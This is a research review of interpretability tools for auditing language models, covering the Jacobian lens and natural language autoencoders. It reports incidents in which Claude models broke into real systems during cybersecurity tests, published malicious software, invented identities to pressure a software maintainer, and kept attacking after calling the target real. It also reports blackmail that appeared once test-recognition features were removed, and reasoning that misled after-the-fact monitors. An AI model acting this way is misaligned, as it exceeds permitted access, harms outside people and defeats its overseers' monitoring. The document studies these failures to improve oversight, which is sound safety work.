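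In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could report changes to their own activations. Their answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the alteration, a linear probe on the same activations was correct 95.8% and 75.0% of the time. One Qwen model gave the same answer on every trial that could be scored, but it stated lower confidence when its activations had been altered (AUROC 0.647). A model fine-tuned to report such changes did so almost perfectly. Similarly, in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected pain state changed a model's behaviour and remained readable in its activations, but the model almost never reported it more often than in control trials.

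These failures are compatible with the positive results, because the successful models were mostly larger and the questions differed. But they show that a model's denial is weak evidence about what its activations contain. The same caution applies to a model's denial that it has an objective.

The injection experiment closest to goals concerns what a model meant to write. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether the word was intentional. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on earlier activations as well as the text, as it would if the model used a record of what it had been about to write. A simpler mechanism that checks whether a word fits the preceding activations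 would give the same result. The experiment also tested only the intention to write a single word, and none of these injection experiments planted an objective and asked the model what it was trying to achieve.

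## Audits of deployed models and of real incidents

An ordinary released model has no deliberately planted goal against which an auditor can check what they find. An auditor who finds "test" or "reward" in its activations can therefore only check whether the reading changes with the situation and whether editing those activations changes the model's behavior. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that turn its Claude models' activations into words, and it soon used one on models that had attacked real computer systems during tests.

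### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens, one of the tools in AuditBench, assumes that every layer uses the same directions for the same concepts, and in early layers its output is mostly unreadable. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead measures what an activation does to the final layer:

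1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a layer $\ell$ and a token position $t$. Compute how a tiny change in each number of the activation there would change each number in the final layer, at that position and at every later one. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian.
2. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's original training text.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by the average matrix, then convert the result into a score for every token, as the model itself does after its last layer.
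4. Sort the tokens by score. The top few words are the reading.

Let $f_{t'}$ be the final layer's activation at position $t'$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over prompts and over all positions with $t' \ge t$. Then

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the vector, $W$ converts it into scores and $\mathrm{softmax}$ turns the scores into the probabilities $p$.

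Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and in the final layer the first number promoted "spider" and the second promoted "web". If a middle layer stored them in the opposite order, $J$ might be $\begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$. A middle activation of $(1, 3)$ would become $(6, 1)$, and the lens would rank "spider" first. The logit lens would leave $(1, 3)$ unchanged and rank "web" first.

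The averaging separates a concept from its use in one text. An activation for "spider" may make the model more likely to say "eight" in a riddle and "cobweb" in a story about an attic. Over many texts these uses should mostly cancel out, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model say "spider" at some point. However, some positions contribute very noisy rates of change. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activations, computed a separate matrix for each group and largely discarded the groups that gave poor readings. Their version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

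### What the lens shows about state

One prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model counted to five, and the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. This is a readable record of progress through a very short task, but it does not show that the model uses the record to decide when to stop. One test would be to replace "halfway" with "done" mid-count and check whether the count ends early.

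The researchers made replacements of this kind for other concepts by measuring how strongly an activation pointed along the lens directions for two words, then swapping the two values and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so several kinds of later computation use the same representation of the country.

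Another replacement shows that the lens can miss information that guides a model's output. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, so something else in the activations must have guided the writing. A learned goal that worked in the same way, as a practised habit, could affect everything a model does without appearing among the words the lens lists.

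According to Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the patterns that the lens reads hold a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers deleted the most active of these patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

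The paper compares these patterns to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that many brain systems can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, are among the outside experts who commented on the work. The paper lists important differences between the model and the brain. The brain's broadcast depends on signals that loop back, while activations pass through a transformer's layers in one direction. It is also unclear whether anything in the model matches the sudden "ignition" that occurs when information enters the brain's workspace. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. The spider experiment would be just as informative about what the model represents if the theory were wrong about the brain.

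### What it shows about tests and goals

One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether Claude will threaten blackmail. Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never made the threat. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", along with "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the shutdown notice. When the researchers switched off the patterns for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

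The edit provides more direct evidence than most probes for testing, because it changed the behaviour that the test was designed to measure. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised that the situation was made up. But the edit could also have weakened the model's caution directly, as Feng and colleagues' edit partly did. Deleting equally active words unrelated to tests would show how much of the effect is specific to the test-related words.

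The researchers tested the lens on models with planted goals. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In one trained to sabotage code, it showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of answers to ordinary programming requests, even where the code looked unremarkable. Nothing similar appeared in an unmodified model. The lens therefore picks up more than the topic of the conversation, but it produces a list of words without showing how they relate. "Reward" could come from "get the highest reward", "this habit once earned a reward" or "the user is asking about rewards". Each lens direction also stands for a single token, so the basic method has no single direction for a goal that takes several words to state, although the researchers describe extensions for short phrases.

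A training experiment gives some evidence that these patterns guide choices. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted tasks also improved, although they had not trained it directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the readings, and deleting these patterns removed most of the improvement. The training had changed something that acted like a standard for choosing actions, rather than a fact about the situation. That standard was a broad disposition to behave well, not a specific outcome that the model plans towards.

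### Turning activations into sentences and back

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May, produce paragraphs instead of single words. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one of which compresses its input while the other rebuilds it. In this case the compressed form is ordinary text:

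1. Make two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and outputs an activation.
2. Give both copies a head start. Another model summarises many snippets of text. The verbaliser learns to write each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
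3. Have the verbaliser describe new activations. Reward it when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation closely from the description, and train the reconstructor on the same descriptions.
4. Penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its earlier way of writing, which helps to keep the text readable.

The training minimises the average squared distance $\mathcal{L}$ between an activation $h$ and its rebuilt version. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

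$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the rebuilt activations had an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step, and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished autoencoders.

This objective does not require descriptions to be true. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text did not mention. False statements about the text were common, and training did not make them rarer. Statements about general themes were true more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement also harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too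 noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. The researchers could make these comparisons only for statements about the text, and had no way to score statements about what the model was trying to do.

Paraphrasing the verbaliser's descriptions or translating them into French reduced the quality of the reconstruction only slightly, which suggests that the descriptions were not written in a code that only the reconstructor could decode.

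### Editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model used. They changed a few words in a description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. In the carrot couplet, they changed the planned rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6 from "rabbit" to "mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and when it did, the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

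In a second experiment, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at one token of the prompt and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they steered with a random direction.

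The second edit is better evidence than the first because it referred to neither odd nor even numbers, so it cannot have worked simply by making one answer a more likely word. It changed the model's representation of the scoring rule, much as the maze edits changed where the cheese appeared to be. It did not change the model's tendency to choose whichever answer the rule rewarded.

### Unspoken recognition of tests

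To measure test recognition, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. They counted a response as showing recognition if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of 50 ordinary programming sessions by Anthropic staff met this standard, and both were about designing evaluations. The recognition rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

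Steering towards "being tested" raised the measured rate on all six evaluations where it was tried, and steering away lowered it. Making the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic never raised the rate and often lowered it, although several of the differences could be noise.

The result of each check has an alternative explanation. Steering adds a direction associated with testing to the activations, so the descriptions may only reflect what the researchers added. The realistic rewrites turned exam questions into casual messages, changing the format as well as the apparent purpose, the same problem that made Devbunova's standard probe misleading. The researchers designed their grader to ignore descriptions that mention only a task's format, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. This helps with the grading but does not show that the verbaliser itself distinguishes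 format from purpose.

The percentages depend heavily on the rule that a response counts if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If the verbaliser wrongly mentioned a test in one description per thousand, about 5% of responses would be counted from these errors alone, since $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$. The method can also miss recognition. In the blackmail test, recognition showed up less often in the descriptions than in the model's own writing, partly because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the remark about a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

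### Another attempt at the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the method to an automated investigator examining a model from the auditing game. Using only the autoencoder and ordinary conversation, the investigator could identify the root cause of the model's odd habits. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible without access to the training data, and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

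The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information from the false documents about reward models. When it received an activation about chocolate in a recipe, it might have supplied the connection from those weights, whether or not the activation contained it. The researchers describe the success as drawing out the model's latent knowledge, which would be true whether the connection came from the weights or the activation. The difference may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but it does matter for deciding what the model represented while it was writing the recipe.

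An audit counted as a success if it established that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon, which a model can know without pursuing high scores. The result also depended on the layer. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and the researchers found the broader concept only with one trained on a layer just before the middle.

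Anthropic built both methods, chose most of the examples and is the only organisation that can freely examine Claude's activations. It has released code for both methods, along with versions for open models, so outsiders can test the techniques but not most of the findings about Claude. The company has published some results that reflect badly on it, including the blackmail that returned when researchers removed the model's recognition that it was being tested. But striking examples selected by its own staff are still weaker evidence than a fixed set of cases chosen by someone else.

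### Models that called a real network simulated

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. They were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. The instructions did not specify which systems were in bounds. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July. In August it found the fourth, which had happened in January.

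Anthropic at first treated the cases mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. In September it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on the model's own statements.

The most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that outside systems installed, while repeatedly stating that its environment was simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions, described the environment as simulated after 72%, and did not address the question after 27%. The difference may be partly because the copies were asked directly, but that does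 not explain why the model so often concluded that its environment was simulated.

Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility around the time it committed to its plan, but almost none did by the time it published the software. The run was so long that the system twice replaced the model's context with a summary. The rate of acknowledgment fell to near zero after the first summary and jumped to about 40% after the second, so the answers may have depended more on what the summaries happened to contain than on the accumulated evidence.

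Anthropic then reran parts of three transcripts with altered evidence, to find out what each model's actions depended on.

| Model | What it said about its situation | Change with little effect on its actions | Change with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The environment is simulated | Technical signs that the internet is real | A line stating outright that the system is live and not a replica |
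| Internal research model | The internet is a complete replica | A real company's name (it stopped in 5.5% of reruns) | A statement in its own reasoning that the environment is real (100% stopped) |
| Opus 4.7 | The target is real but part of the exercise | A record showing a long-established business (69% to 67% continued) | A notice that access is not permitted (23% continued) |

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the technical signs increased how often it said the target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. It went outside its permitted environment in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. The blunt statement stopped it from carrying out the original plan, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

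The three models therefore needed different corrections. Opus 4.7 usually described the target as a real company, so there was no reason to expect more evidence of that to change its actions, but evidence about permission did change them. The internal model's actions depended on whether it concluded in its reasoning that the environment was real, but it reached that conclusion only with difficulty. Mythos 5 could write that the target might be real and still continue the attack. Someone who saw only the attacks could have attributed all three to the same mistake.

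Mythos 5's recent activity also affected whether it stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The reminder was still in its context, but had less influence as the model continued with its plan.

### What the activations added

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders and the template lens to look for doubts that Mythos 5 did not write down. The template lens scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Among 234 actions where the model's text explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoder described it as real in 44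 (19%), though the surrounding text expressed no such doubt.

These readings suggest that the activations sometimes represented a different assessment from the one in the text. The evidence is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges. The autoencoder's descriptions include invented details, and one that calls a payment page "real" may mean only that the page loaded properly. The autoencoder's error rate in environments that were actually simulated would be a useful comparison for the 19%.

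In 4% of the model's reassuring answers to follow-up questions, the autoencoder consistently described the model as rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But the model's answers contradicted each other, so at least some were not honest reports of a belief. The share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. The model may also have had no single belief. It might have computed an answer to each question when asked, and decided what to do next without using any of those answers.

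### Attacks that continued when the target was known to be real

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test with a deliberate internet connection. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, a model took unapproved action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. It could not establish when the model had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional exercise.

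To investigate further, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident at AISI without an internet connection:

1. They stopped the original transcript just before the attack and produced the kind of summary that the model normally receives in a long task.
2. They added up to 16 facts to the summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real.
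3. In some runs, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the results of its actions.
4. In others, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 more often than not described the attack as harmful and out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 facts. When a section telling it not to attack was also added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

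Of the three ways adaptation can fail, this looks most like registering a change without using it. But a direct question can prompt the model to draw a conclusion it may not have drawn while acting. Reading the activations just before the attack, with and without the added facts, could help distinguish the two explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not test this.

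The replays are also limited because they began with an attack already under way, and the new facts arrived in a summary, not as an instruction from a person. The replays were themselves simulations, so a model that called one a simulation would have been right. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. Opus 5.5 did not attack, but they suspect this was partly because it recognised that they were testing its conduct.

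Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions found in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in conditions where they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors would have supported both answers, so the model's reasoning was biased towards the one that let it continue. In the runs where models attacked, their reasoning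 mentioned possible harm to real people in 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

### Why written reasoning may reveal less

Biased reasoning can also mislead the programs that developers use to monitor their models. Anthropic found that monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour.

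*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a further reason not to rely on what models write, which is that they may not put their misconduct into words. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to work out the complete mechanisms of neural networks. By December 2026 it had shifted towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring activations for this unstated misconduct and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

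Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less informative because more capable models can do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can reason silently will not necessarily hide its goals, but it can work out a plan in its activations without writing down steps that a monitor could read.

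The available alternatives to reading what a model writes are still less trustworthy. In its September investigation, Anthropic most trusted written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It was less certain about its readings of activations.
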